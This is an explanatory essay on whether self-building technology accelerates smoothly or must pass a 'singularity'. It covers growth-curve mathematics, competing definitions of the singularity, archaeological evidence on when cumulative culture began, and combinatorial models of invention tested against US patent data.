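# Does technology that builds on itself accelerate steadily, or must it pass a special point?

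## What does it mean for technology to accelerate without a special point?

Accelerating technological change is the idea that technology improves faster and faster because people use existing technology to make new technology. A lathe with an accurate screw cuts more accurate screws, which go into better lathes. Engineers lay out new computer chips with software that runs on older chips. Such technology is cumulative, meaning that later forms depend on earlier ones that people kept, copied and improved.

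Many writers expect accelerating technology to lead to a singular moment, usually called "the singularity", after which history follows different rules. Others expect only continued acceleration. In their view, the world of 2100 may differ from that of 2000 by more than 2000 differed from 1900, but no date along the way marks a change in kind. Both camps start from the same observations, and they disagree partly because "accelerating" and "singularity" each have several meanings.

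### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind acceleration is short:

1. People make new technology with existing technology.
2. An improvement in technology therefore also improves the means of making further improvements.
3. Each round of improvement is therefore larger than the one before, or arrives sooner.
4. So progress speeds up.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. The second holds for some inventions much more than for others. A better microscope helps researchers find new materials and drugs, while a better armchair does little to help anyone invent other things. Somebody also has to want the improvement. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Technological acceleration* attributes this demand to competition. Once one producer gets the same result with less effort, rivals have to adopt the method or fall behind, which pushes researchers to look for still more efficient methods.

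The third step is the weak one. Better tools make the next improvement easier to reach, but people may find the easy improvements first. If the remaining problems get harder as fast as the tools get better, each round of improvement will be the same size as the last. The first two steps establish that a feedback loop exists, but not how strong it is. None of the steps implies a special date either. An argument for one needs another premise, either about the strength of the feedback or about a particular thing that technology will reach.

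### Two senses of "accelerating"

Suppose that some measure of technology, say output per hour of work, stands at 100 and grows by 2% a year. In the first year it gains 2. After 35 years it has doubled to 200, and the yearly gain has doubled to 4. Technology is therefore accelerating if measured by its yearly gain, but not if measured by its growth rate, which is the yearly change divided by the current size and stays at 2%. This is exponential growth, in which the constant growth rate keeps the doubling time constant.

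Yearly gains can rise while the growth rate falls. The square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 increase by growing amounts (3, 5, 7 and 9), but their growth rate drops from 300% to 125%, then 78%, then 56%. Weak feedback produces curves of this general shape. So if more happens every decade, the growth rate may be rising, constant or falling.

Growth is super-exponential if the growth rate rises without limit, and such growth eventually overtakes every exponential. There are at least two kinds. In double exponential growth, the growth rate rises exponentially, but the level stays finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as a power of the current level, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The table gives the year in which each of three curves reaches a given multiple of its starting level. All three take ten years to double for the first time.

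| Multiple of starting level | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 10 | year 10 | year 10 |
| 4 | year 20 | year 15.8 | year 15 |
| 8 | year 30 | year 20 | year 17.5 |
| 16 | year 40 | year 23.2 | year 18.75 |
| 1,024 | year 100 | year 34.6 | a week before year 20 |
| 1,048,576 | year 200 | year 43.9 | ten minutes before year 20 |
| Infinity | never | never | year 20 |

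Each hyperbolic doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … adds up to 20, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. The double exponential doublings also get shorter, but slowly enough that their total length grows without limit. The two curves are so close for the first fifteen years that a historian with records from only that period could hardly tell whether growth would become infinite at year twenty.

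The shape of a growth curve depends on the strength of the feedback loop behind it. If the yearly gain is proportional to the existing level, growth is exponential. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) found that models with increasing returns, where doubling knowledge more than doubles the yearly gain, normally produce super-exponential growth. Whether the curve then reaches infinity depends on the exact form of the equation.

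### Five kinds of special point

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. Two of them, accelerating change and self-improving technology, involve no special point. Most of the others amount to one of five things.

One is a mathematical infinity, or finite-time singularity, which is the date at which a growth model reaches infinity, as in year 20 of the hyperbolic column. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives an example in which machines design their own successors. Each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last. The first takes two years to produce the next, and the following generations take one year, six months, three months and so on, so speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within four years. Chalmers adds that physics forbids this, and Sandberg doubts that many people believe in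 a literal infinity, but still keeps such models. Physicists treat the infinities in theories of gravity as marking where the theory stops applying. An infinity in a growth model similarly suggests that something outside the model will take over before that date, though the model doesn't show what.

A growth mode is a long period with a roughly constant growth rate, and the special point can be the changeover from one mode to the next, which does not require anything to become infinite. Sandberg reports a fit by the economist Robin Hanson in which world output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The growth rate hardly rises within each era, and nearly all of the acceleration happens in the two changeovers. This is close to the opposite of smooth acceleration, although the two can look alike when viewed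 over a long enough timespan.

Another kind of special point is a capability threshold, an ability that changes what can happen next. The usual candidate is the ability to design machines better than people do. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good expected a machine with this ability to set off an "intelligence explosion", and Chalmers treats such an explosion as the core sense of "singularity". Technology can cross a threshold without accelerating. In the simplest model that Sandberg discusses, human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. If people stand at 100 and machines start at 10 and gain 2 a year, machines catch up in year 45 and are the most capable minds after that, although their rate of progress has not changed.

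A limit of prediction is a date beyond which present-day forecasters can say nothing useful. It depends partly on what those forecasters know, so someone better informed might see further. The limit can also have causes unrelated to superhuman minds. Sandberg describes Hamacher's simple model of supply and demand, in which small errors about today's market can grow exponentially, so forecasts eventually fail even though the rules never change.

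The last of the five is an inflection point, the moment on an S-shaped curve when the yearly gain peaks. In the standard S-curve, the logistic, the yearly gain is proportional both to the level reached and to the distance left below a ceiling. The curve looks exponential at first, and the yearly gain peaks at half the ceiling. But the percentage growth rate falls from the start, so the inflection is a turning point only if we measure acceleration by yearly gains. It may also have already passed. Sandberg cites a fit by D. J. LePoire that puts the midpoint of progress in physics at 1925.

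These five are logically separate, and some writers accept one while rejecting others. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of accelerating change, defended double exponential growth but, as Sandberg recounts, tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed too unlikely. Muehlhauser (2012) defends an intelligence explosion without assuming that technological trends are exponential or that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) will continue. Nick Bostrom begins *Superintelligence* (2014) by observing that history seems to show a sequence of growth modes, each much faster than the last, but doesn't put much weight on this observation. Bostrom also avoids the word "singularity" because it has been applied to miscellaneous notions. Thorstad nevertheless lists the book among the defences of "the singularity hypothesis",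 meaning a discontinuity in human history brought about by artificial agents. They disagree here about the word, but both have a capability threshold in mind.

### Early statements

The oldest versions of the idea described acceleration without a special point. In 1910 the American architect Daniel Burnham told a town planning conference in London that knowledge was growing exponentially. He noted how much development had sped up within fifty years, and expected the next two generations to demand and get results that would astonish his own generation.

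The designer Buckminster Fuller came closer to describing a mechanism. In 1938 he coined the word "ephemeralization" for doing more with less. Next Big Idea Club's *Inventor of the Future* describes an early case, a house designed to be mass-produced in a factory. It had to be light enough to deliver anywhere in the country, so Fuller used aluminium instead of heavy materials such as concrete and relied on tension instead of compression. He later extended the idea to technology in general, which on this view grows smaller, lighter and more abstract. This can lead to acceleration because material and effort saved in one place become available for the next improvement. But the process can continue for centuries without reaching a special point.

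The idea of a special point comes from one sentence in an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and fellow mathematician and one of the founders of computing, about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which life as we know it would have to end. He gave no argument for why acceleration would lead to a singularity, and people who later quoted him tended to overlook the hedge "the appearance".

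The term "essential singularity" is also odd. In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity has no limit, finite or infinite, and takes on almost every possible value however close to the point one looks. A point where a function simply goes to infinity is called a pole. Ulam does not explain the term and may not have meant it so exactly, but taken literally, it fits a limit on prediction better than it fits an infinity.

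Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the term "singularity" into its present use in 1983 and popularized it with an essay in 1993. He tied this special point to superhuman intelligence, and in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) he presents it as the result of acceleration. He supposes that computers keep improving exponentially for another few decades, asks what the most important application of that improvement would be, and answers that it would be creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans.

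### Yudkowsky's three schools

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for all of these things. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools and identified a modest core claim and a much bolder claim for each.

Kurzweil is the main advocate of the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes, even though technological change feeds on itself. Change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The school's strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given invention will arrive.

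Yudkowsky calls Vinge's school the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. Human brains have produced all technological progress so far. The school's core claim is that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future becomes stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future becomes absolutely unpredictable. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, a person would have to play chess at its level. Predicting anything a superhuman mind does would likewise require being as intelligent as that mind.

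The third school is the intelligence explosion, as described by Good and by Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours could use their extra intelligence to make themselves smarter still. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises sharply until it reaches physical limits. This depends on the average exceeding one. If it were 0.9, a first improvement would lead, on average, to ten in total, including itself, before the chain died out.

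Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support each other. Fast progress brings smarter minds nearer, and smarter minds would make progress faster and the future stranger. The strong claims, however, tend to contradict each other. Someone who extends Moore's law through the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the technology of 2099 claims to foresee what minds beyond human understanding will do, which the event horizon rules out. The forecast also assumes that progress keeps its old pace when the designers are no longer human, which the strong intelligence explosion denies. Yudkowsky does not spell it out, but the remaining two claims also conflict, since a rapid ascent to superintelligence is a definite prediction about the period that is supposed to be unpredictable.

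Yudkowsky left the inflection point off the list of singularity schools. An old FAQ of the Extropians, a futurist movement, had defined the singularity as this point, when technological development is at its fastest. Yudkowsky objected that the definition has no premises or conclusions. That seems too harsh, because whether growth is about to slow matters a good deal to anyone extrapolating it. Yudkowsky's objection to mixing the schools is stronger. A chart of smooth exponential progress is evidence for the first school's strong claim, and the more accurately it predicts progress after machines take over the design work, the stronger the evidence against the other two schools.

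## When did technology begin to build on itself?

The argument for acceleration depends on people making new technology from older technology, which they may not have done for most of prehistory. Hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) have made stone tools for about 3.3 million years, but for most of that time the tools were so simple that each maker could perhaps have worked them out alone. Technology eventually became cumulative. If this happened because something passed a critical level, the history of technology already includes at least one threshold.

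### The ratchet

Many animals learn from each other, so culture in the broad sense is not unique to humans. Cumulative culture, on a common definition used in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, produces behaviour that no individual could have invented alone. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues compared the way it builds up to a ratchet. Someone improves a fishing net, others copy it well enough to keep the improvement, and the next inventor starts from the better net. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, Tomasello's group argued that humans have such a ratchet and other apes do not.

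Traditions can decay as well as improve, unlike a ratchet, which turns only one way. *Cumulative culture in nonhumans* describes apparent improvements in how the monkeys of Koshima in Japan handle sweet potatoes and wheat, but it rejects the idea of one-way progress for both monkeys and people. Its human example is Tasmania, where a small population seems to have lost useful skills over thousands of years.

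### How many learners a skill needs

The best-known explanation of the Tasmanian losses comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagines N people who all try to copy whoever is best at some skill, such as making nets. The larger the group, the further its best member is likely to stand above the average. With the distribution of skill that Henrich assumes, the gap is β ln N, where β measures how much copies vary and ln is the natural logarithm. But copying is imperfect. Most copies fall short of the original, typically by an amount α, while a few lucky ones surpass it. The lucky copies bring the average loss down to α − 0.577β. Subtracting this loss from the gap gives the change in average skill over one generation:

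change in average skill = β (ln N + 0.577) − α

Skill improves if this number is positive and decays if it is negative. The two effects cancel at a critical group size, N* = e^(α/β − 0.577). This size grows exponentially with α/β, which measures how hard the skill is to pass on.

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed to keep it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 84 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
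| 9 | 4,550 |

So the population threshold in the model depends on how difficult a skill is, and there is no single size at which a group's technology as a whole becomes cumulative. A group of 800 people would keep getting better at a skill with a difficulty of 7 while slowly forgetting one with a difficulty of 8.

### The Tasmanian case

People walked from Australia to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes.

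Some of this difference seems to be due to loss. At a site called Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then vanished. Fish bones disappeared from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, though one archaeologist suspects that the bones came from the stomachs of seals and that the Tasmanians never fished. The Tasmanians' stone tools, however, became somewhat finer over the same period. Henrich estimates that a typical skill had about 800 learners, and a group that small should lose its hardest skills while still improving its easy ones.

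Some archaeologists argue instead that the Tasmanians dropped tools that were no longer worth the effort in their climate. Henrich points to Tierra del Fuego, which is colder than Tasmania and offered similar food. People there had bows, seal nets and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to make, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north. Another explanation is drift, in which a small group loses tools by chance. Henrich replies that random losses would not be concentrated among the hardest skills, and that people would have reinvented such useful tools over the following millennia.

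Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute most of this. They accept only the loss of bone points as certain, and these are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians still wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and put up waterproof shelters, all of which are harder. This is a serious objection because the model predicts that the hardest skills are lost first. Henrich had suggested that the bone tools were used to make warm clothing. If so, the lost craft was harder than making the points alone, but the evidence is indirect. In their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) deferred Tasmania to a separate paper and said that the theory depends little on it.

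They also disagree about how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues cite fieldwork in which members of small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best expert. They also cite simulations in which learning only from parents produces no link between population and skill. Henrich had already considered a mixture, in which people copy the best expert a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise. The whole change in skill is then multiplied by p, so the critical population stays the same.

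But because p also multiplies the copying loss, this result assumes that children who copy their parents lose nothing on average. If they lost as much as people do when copying an expert, the critical population for a skill with a difficulty of 8, with half of all learning from parents, would rise from 1,674 to about 2.8 million. Henrich and colleagues give a better defence in their reply, where they argue that people learn from their parents first and later switch to someone else only if that person is visibly more successful. Vaesen's own earlier paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), also partly supports the model, which largely held up when Vaesen changed several of its assumptions.

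Comparisons of real societies give the idea only modest support. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology, such as an environment where food often runs short. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools. Henrich and colleagues object that these studies counted the members of each group, whereas the theory concerns everyone who shares information, including neighbours. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because we have no record of who shared information with whom in the Stone Age.

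Laboratory results are mixed as well. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger or better-connected groups accumulated more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made progress over the generations when they could study only one earlier paper plane, and made none when they could study two or four. Several designs may have been too much to remember. Population size probably matters for some skills, but Tasmania is weak evidence for a threshold.

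### What the stone tools show

A more direct approach is to look for when tools became too complicated for one person to invent. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, measured complexity by counting procedural units, the distinct steps in making a tool. As a baseline for what is possible without accumulated knowledge, they used tools used by other primates, stones flaked by inexperienced people, and random flaking. These took between one and six steps.

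ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that tools stayed within the baseline from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago. Over the next 1.2 million years, they took four to seven steps to make, barely above the baseline. After about 600,000 years ago, they took five to eighteen. Controlled fire, wooden structures and blades fixed to handles also appear in the Middle Pleistocene, the geological age that includes this date.

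This looks like a long plateau followed by a rise, which is what a threshold would produce. But the method finds the latest plausible start, and the real start may be earlier. People may have been copying and improving tools long before they made anything a lone inventor couldn't, and a baseline set at that level would not detect those improvements. Wood, hide and plant fibre also rarely survive, so a group with good nets and simple stone tools would seem less advanced than it was. Other estimates are less precise. *Shared intentionality* places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago.

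Research from 2025 makes the beginning of stone technology look more gradual. *Flake production* (Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) found that primates that pound with stone hammers on stone anvils regularly knock off flakes by accident. Early hominins could therefore have had sharp flakes before anyone thought of making them, and deliberate flaking could have grown out of pounding. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses a statistical method to estimate from known sites that the Oldowan, the early tradition of simple cores and flakes, began 3.15 to 3.44 million years ago, or 3.89 million years ago if an older, disputed kind of tool is counted as Oldowan. Even before that, hominins may have relied on bone splinters or naturally sharp stones.

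Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps in the dates of African Oldowan sites and found none long enough to suggest that hominins ever forgot how to make stone tools. If one unbroken tradition connects these sites, hominins passed on a skill for more than a million years without improving it much, and faithful copying is not enough to make technology accumulate. But untrained people today can work out the basic flaking techniques on their own, so hominins may instead have kept reinventing them. Neither of these 2025 studies tests whether complexity began to rise rapidly 600,000 years ago.

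### Growth, bursts and losses

Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, found that culture grows exponentially only if it makes people more creative, so copying alone would not be enough.

Suppose a group invents ten things per generation and forgets 5% of what it knows. Its stock of knowledge levels off at 200 things, because the group then forgets ten per generation. If the group forgot nothing, the stock would keep growing, but only by ten things per generation, so its percentage growth rate would fall. For exponential growth, the number of inventions has to rise with the stock. If every hundred known things lead to eight new ones per generation, and people forget five, knowledge grows by 3% per generation.

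This arithmetic also has a threshold. With four new things instead of eight, inventions that build on old knowledge would no longer make up for forgetting, and growth would stop at a ceiling or turn into decline. A group could cross the threshold by inventing more or by forgetting less. Enquist and colleagues suggest that greater individual creativity may have been the first step towards human culture, since it gave people something worth copying. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, emphasize accurate copying instead. The two views are easy to combine, because growth depends on the difference between the rates of invention and forgetting.

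Actual tool kits do not grow this smoothly. The archaeological record contains long periods with little change, sudden bursts and occasional losses of whole groups of skills. Archaeologists often attribute bursts to changes in climate or the brain, but Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015), in *Evolution in leaps*, show that bursts can occur without either. In their simulation, rare "lucky leaps" occur at a constant rate, and each makes up to twenty related tools possible. Once somebody has invented a fishing net, for example, weights to sink it become useful. People quickly invent the related tools, and growth then slows until the next leap. The tool kit therefore grows in steps even though the people and their surroundings stay the same.

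Losses work in a similar way. A group that forgets how to make weights will soon reinvent them, since it still has nets. If it forgets how to make nets, it loses the weights too and can't recover until another lucky leap. If tools also disappear at random, the tool kit eventually stops growing at a size that depends on the population. The number of tools a group keeps also depends on who knows what. A group of 100 in which 10 people know everything and the rest know half keeps about as many tools as a group of fewer than 75 people who all know everything.

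The shape of the curve depends on which kinds of invention are possible. If no tools are lost, leaps and their related tools accumulate at a constant rate on average, while combining tools can produce exponential growth or, in some versions, something faster. The same history can look like a staircase over a short period and a smooth curve over a long one, so a burst in the record is poor evidence of a special point. Modern data show a similar mixture of small and large steps. In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) studied 14 years of competitions in which entrants could copy each other's code, and counted 16 successful small changes for every successful leap.

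Lucky leaps may not explain the largest upheavals. *Game-Changing Innovations* attributes some of them to inventions that change how culture itself evolves. A new source of food, for instance, can support more people, who in turn invent more and forget less. In *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, if existing culture saves people effort, they can spend more effort adding to it. A society can then have two stable levels of culture, one low and one high, and a large enough push would move it across a true threshold from one to the other.

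### Was there a threshold at the start?

The evidence favours a gradual start over a single threshold, but does not settle the question. Toolmaking may have grown out of accidental flaking, and in Henrich's model each skill starts to accumulate at a different population size. Better copying, larger networks, greater creativity or a few lucky inventions could each explain the rise in complexity after 600,000 years ago, and only some of these involve a threshold. The rise also took place over hundreds of thousands of years, during which some tools remained simple.

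Even if accumulation began at a sharp threshold, we could infer little from that about its future. Accumulation begins when gains exceed losses, but meeting that condition doesn't produce another jump later, or even acceleration. In Henrich's model, a group above the critical size improves by the same amount every generation, with no second threshold. With values that Alex Mesoudi uses in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2011), 100 learners, α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, average skill rises by about 0.06 per generation forever, so the percentage growth rate falls. Mesoudi keeps the same kind of starting threshold and adds the plausible assumption that more complex knowledge takes more effort to learn. There is still no second threshold, and progress slows and stops at a ceiling because each generation spends more of its effort catching up with the last.

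A later threshold would need its own cause, such as an invention that makes learning much easier or increases the number of inventors. The models allow for such inventions but do not predict whether or when one will come.

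## Do new combinations of old technologies make progress speed up?

Enquist and colleagues showed that knowledge grows exponentially if each generation adds the same number of new things for every hundred already known. For the growth rate to rise, each known thing has to lead to more inventions as the number of known things grows. Combining things could have this effect. Ten items can form 45 pairs, or 4.5 per item, while a hundred can form 4,950, or 49.5 per item.

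The view that inventions combine existing parts is old. The sociologist William Ogburn argued in *Social Change* (1922) that the more a society has to invent with, the more it will invent. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur built a general theory in which each technology is assembled from simpler ones and can become part of later ones. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, better metalworking and the wine press. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) attributes to Arthur the conjecture that combination explains the rapid growth of technology since the industrial revolution.

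### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that people could make next from what they already have. Each new item brings further items within reach. The theory of the adjacent possible expresses this in one equation:

M(t+1) = M(t) + Σ α_i × C(M(t), i)

M(t) is the number of different items, such as tools or goods, at step t. Each combination has i items, and the sum (Σ) runs from i = 1 to M(t). C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i items from M(t), so C(10, 2) is 45 and C(10, 3) is 120. α_i is the chance that a combination of i items yields something new and useful in one step. This chance falls as i rises, because large combinations are harder to get right.

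Suppose that only pairs count and that each pair has a 1% chance of success.

| Items | Possible pairs | New items in one step | Growth in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.45 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 49.5 | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 | 499.5% |

A society that starts with 10 items has about 18 after ten steps, 69 after twenty and a million after twenty-seven. The rule is the same throughout, but someone who saw only the record would probably conclude that something important had happened shortly after step 20. So a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise is not evidence of a special point.

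Other processes can produce the same growth curve as combination, so the curve is not evidence that combination caused it. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, suggest that an equation for combinatorial innovation describes human technology, from perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago to billions of kinds of goods today. They concede that a simpler model could also fit the economic record if outside factors raised the rate of invention over a century or two.

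The equation also gives every pair a new chance at each step, including pairs already tried. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on models of combination, examines a stricter version in which each pair is tried only once. With the same 1% success rate, 100 ideas become 149, then 210, and the numbers explode by about the sixth round. But under this rule, growth accelerates only if a society starts with enough ideas. On average, a society that starts with 10 ideas stops between 10 and 11, because it runs out of untried pairs. One that starts with 50 levels off at about 90, whereas one that starts with 51 slows almost to a halt near 100 and then takes off.

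### Luck, losses and infinity

The original equation allows fractions of an item, leaves out chance and assumes that items never disappear. Steel and colleagues correct all three faults with a model in which whole items appear and vanish at random. They allow combinations of any size and set the chance that a given combination of i items produces a new item at 0.01^i per unit of time. Starting from 10 items with no losses, the number reaches infinity after 242 time units on average, with a standard deviation of only 12. By their formula, going from 10 items to 100 takes about 195 of those units, and going from 100 to infinity takes the other 47. Going from 1,000 to infinity takes less than a hundredth of a unit.

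Losses make the outcome uncertain. When each item also had a 1% chance of vanishing per step, seven of ten simulated runs exploded and three lost everything. With 10 items, a society gains about 0.105 items per step and loses 0.1, so a little bad luck can wipe out its whole collection. With 100 items, it gains 1.7 and loses 1. Steel and colleagues prove that the model always ends in explosion or extinction, because they assume that gains eventually rise much faster than losses. That assumption doesn't hold in Kolodny's simulation, where tool kits levelled off.

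In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2025), Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto derive hyperbolic growth from the same equation by shrinking the length of a step towards zero, making time continuous. If only pairs count, the gain per year is proportional to the square of the stock. The growth rate is then proportional to the stock, which follows a hyperbola to infinity. If combinations of every size count, the gain per year rises exponentially with the stock. The gain then follows a hyperbola over time, while the stock goes to infinity much more slowly.

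The random model reaches infinity only because the wait between inventions can become arbitrarily short. If every step takes a fixed time, the stock is finite at every date, because a finite number of items has a finite number of combinations. In the example with pairs, the number of digits in the stock still eventually doubles at each step, which is double exponential growth. Real inventions take time to build and test, so combination alone is a reason to expect acceleration but not an infinity.

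A model with no infinity can still contain a threshold. Hordijk and Kauffman (2022), in *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution*, added the fact that some goods, such as hammers and computers, help people make other goods without being used up. They looked for self-sustaining networks, in which people can make every good from a few starting materials with help from other goods in the network. In one run, such a network appeared in a single step and contained 337 of the 405 existing goods. This sudden change did not alter the growth curve, because help with production does not affect the rate of invention in their simulation.

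### What patents show

US patents provide a long record of how inventions combine technologies, because the patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) found that 77% of patents from 1790 to 2010 had at least two codes. The share with a single code fell from nearly half in the 19th century to about 12% by the end of that period.

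Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and distinct combinations of codes all grew exponentially and at similar rates. After that, new codes became much rarer, but new combinations kept appearing. About 60% of new patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used, and this share hardly changed over almost two centuries. Inventors could evidently keep inventing without a rapid supply of new basic technologies. The codes are an imperfect measure, though, because examiners decide when to add one, and a new technology filed under an old code isn't counted as new.

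These findings support the view that most inventions are combinations. They don't show that combination makes invention speed up, because the 60% share describes what patents consist of, not how fast they arrive. Solé and colleagues studied the speed by comparing the number of patents per year with the total so far, N. They assumed that the yearly number is proportional to N^β and estimated the exponent β:

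- During the industrial revolution, β was about 1, which means exponential growth.
- From then until the 1990s, β was about 0.5, which makes the total grow like the square numbers, at a falling percentage rate.
- In the last part of the record, which ends in 2010, β was about 2 by one estimate and 1.5 by another. Any exponent above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date if it lasts.

The best-fitting curve for the years since 1980 reached infinity in 2027 and implied that the total number of patents would quadruple between 2010 and mid-2023. But the US patent office issued patent number 8,000,000 in 2011 and number 12,000,000 in 2024, an increase of only 50%. Solé and colleagues had warned that the result depends on the years chosen and that changes in patent office policy affect the numbers. Such predicted dates are generally unreliable. Bellina and colleagues recall an older calculation about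 world population, in which Charlemagne would have predicted an infinite population in 300 years and Napoleon in about 30.

Bellina and colleagues fit an exponential curve to the number of patents since 1900 and explain why growth was not hyperbolic. They treat codes as the ingredients and patents as the products. The number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes, and codes increased by a roughly constant number per year until 1980, so patents grew exponentially over time. In this model, a new patent adds nothing to the ingredients. Combination leads to runaway growth only if its products become parts for further combinations, and most patents may add little that others build on.

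Old parts also go out of use. Solé and colleagues show that this can prevent a runaway even when new inventions become parts. Suppose inventors combine pairs but use only the latest 1,000 inventions. They always have the same number of pairs to choose from, 499,500, and at a 1% success rate they produce 4,995 inventions at every step.

The outcome is different if old inventions fade from use slowly and never disappear completely. In one version of the model, the yearly gain is proportional to N^((1 − γ)k), where k is the number of inventions in a combination and γ measures how fast they fade. For pairs, the model has a finite-time singularity if γ is below 0.5, exponential growth if it is exactly 0.5, and slower growth if it is higher. A small change in how long people keep using old technology can therefore determine whether the model has a singularity.

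### More ideas than anyone can develop

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman raises a more basic objection to endless acceleration. He compares research to the work of an agricultural station that crosses existing plants to breed new varieties. There are many possible crosses, but someone has to grow and test each one. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited by people's capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, not by their ability to think of new ones. Thomas Edison, for instance, had plenty of materials to try as a light bulb filament, but he had to test thousands of them.

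*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the argument with an example of 100 starting ideas. If testing a pair costs $1 million, US output in 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. In the fifth round there are 1.6 million untried pairs, and testing them all would take less than a tenth of that output. In the sixth there are 153 million, far more than the entire output could cover. After that, additional pairs don't speed up progress, and the pace depends on how much people spend on research.

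This usually produces exponential growth. Suppose that each test costs $1 million and 1% of tests succeed, so each success costs $100 million on average, and that each success adds $40 million a year to output. A country that spends 5% of its output on tests then grows by 2% a year. When output doubles, so does the number of tests, but the growth rate is still 2%.

The growth rate depends on how much each successful combination costs. If successful combinations become harder to find and each costs $200 million, growth falls to 1%. If each doubling of output halves the cost, the growth rate doubles each time, from 2% to 4% to 8%, and growth is hyperbolic. Weitzman's model likewise allows growth to stop, continue steadily or run to infinity, depending on how difficult combination becomes. It does not predict which will happen, though there is evidence that ideas have been getting harder to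 find.

The patent record supports Weitzman's premise. The US patent system classifies inventions using about 161,000 codes, which make 13 billion possible pairs and far more combinations of three or more. Youn and colleagues found that inventors had used only a tiny fraction of these combinations. Many of the unused ones are surely worthless, but there are so many that a shortage of combinations is unlikely to be holding invention back.

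If Weitzman is right, combination explains an early period of acceleration better than a future one. A society with few technologies can try most of the combinations they make possible, so each new technology speeds up invention. Later it has more possibilities than it can test. This change is a kind of special point, but acceleration ends there and gives way to steady growth.

### Better ideas and more ideas

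Counting inventions also leaves out how good they are. The light bulb mattered because it was better than a candle. Jones therefore gives every combination a random productivity and assumes that people use only the best one they have found. Most combinations are poor, and Jones repeats the example of chicken ice cream, which is attributed to the economist George Akerlof.

If the productivity of new combinations follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, improvements become rare very quickly as technology gets better. Half of all new combinations beat a technology with a productivity of 0, about one in six beats a technology at 1, and fewer than one in three million beats a technology at 5.

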